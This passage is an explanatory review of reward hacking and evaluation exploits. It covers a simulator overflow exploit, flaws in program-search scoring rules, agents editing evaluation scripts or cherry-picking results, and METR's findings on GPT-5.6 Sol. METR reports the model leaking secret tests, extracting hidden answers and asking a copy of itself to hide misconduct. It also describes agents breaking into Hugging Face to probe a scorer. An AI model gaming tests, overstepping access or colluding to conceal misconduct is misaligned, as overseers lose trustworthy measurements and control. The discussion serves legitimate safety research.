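Exploitative solutions are older than language models. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1998 report of an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to land a simulated aircraft. The algorithm learned to produce a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which gave the landing a perfect score.

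Zhang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their search for programs that solve logic problems. Their system produced 414 programs and tested all of them briefly on problems with up to 640 variables. It tested the more promising ones for longer on problems with up to 1,280 variables, and the best ones on problems with up to 2,560. The system could therefore generate many programs without testing each one thoroughly.

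An expert wrote a scoring rule that used results on smaller problems to predict how much work a program would need on a problem with 2,000 variables. The rule ranked one program second out of 414, even though that program had results only for problems with up to 320 variables. Another program had solved problems with 1,810 variables but ranked sixth. The less-tested program ranked higher because its early results fit a favorable growth curve almost perfectly, so the rule gave almost no weight to a less favorable curve.

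The combined ranking from 42 scoring rules put the less-tested program 172nd, partly because some of the rules rewarded proven performance on large problems. Zhang and colleagues consider the expert rule's high ranking of this program an example of how a program could exploit a fixed score, but they don't show that it did badly on large problems. If the objective is speed at 2,000 variables, the high ranking may be an estimation error, and a test at that size would show whether it is.

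The expert rule was still useful. One search that relied on it alone found a program that typically solved problems with 1,810 variables in 68,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for the top program in the original combined ranking. Another search used a narrower rule, which scored programs only by how many 320-variable problems they solved, and tried 62 more programs without improving on the starting one. The starting program could already solve most problems with 453 variables, so the rule left little room to distinguish a better program from it.

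In early experiments with fewer restrictions, some of Zhang and colleagues' agents changed the evaluation scripts or selected only favorable results. In response, the researchers gave each agent a fixed role and limited what it could modify. An agent that can't edit the evaluation scripts can't use that exploit, however many candidates it generates, but it may still find programs that benefit from a flaw in the scoring rule.

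Searching for better prompts can create the same problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case reported by Wahi (2026), in which a system changed a language model's instructions. One change raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model imitated the desired wording but was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

These cases show that exploits occur, but not how common they are. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking exploit than an uneventful search, and they can't report exploits they missed. They also rarely report how much computation went into producing candidates and how much into checking them. Without a record of the search, nobody can tell whether an exploit came from producing more candidates or from checking them more. In the aircraft simulation, for example, the search might have found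 the exploit by chance early on or refined a weaker one over many generations.

### Cheating in capability evaluations

Exploits can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

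| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The estimate is more than twenty times as high when cheating counts as success. It is also very sensitive to a few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR considers none of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's ability and says the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

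In some of these cases, the model tried to get information from the evaluation itself. In one task, it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR later investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

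Investigating a scorer is not clearly either generation or scrutiny, because it adds no candidate at first and need not check an existing one. But it can reveal which exploits would succeed, so an agent with a large budget might use computation on it before looking for a solution. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not report how much computation the model used to investigate the scorer, so it can't show whether a larger budget would have led to more cheating.

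METR could count only the cheating it detected. It finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because more serious problems might also have been visible. But OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR warns that if a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have learned to avoid detection.
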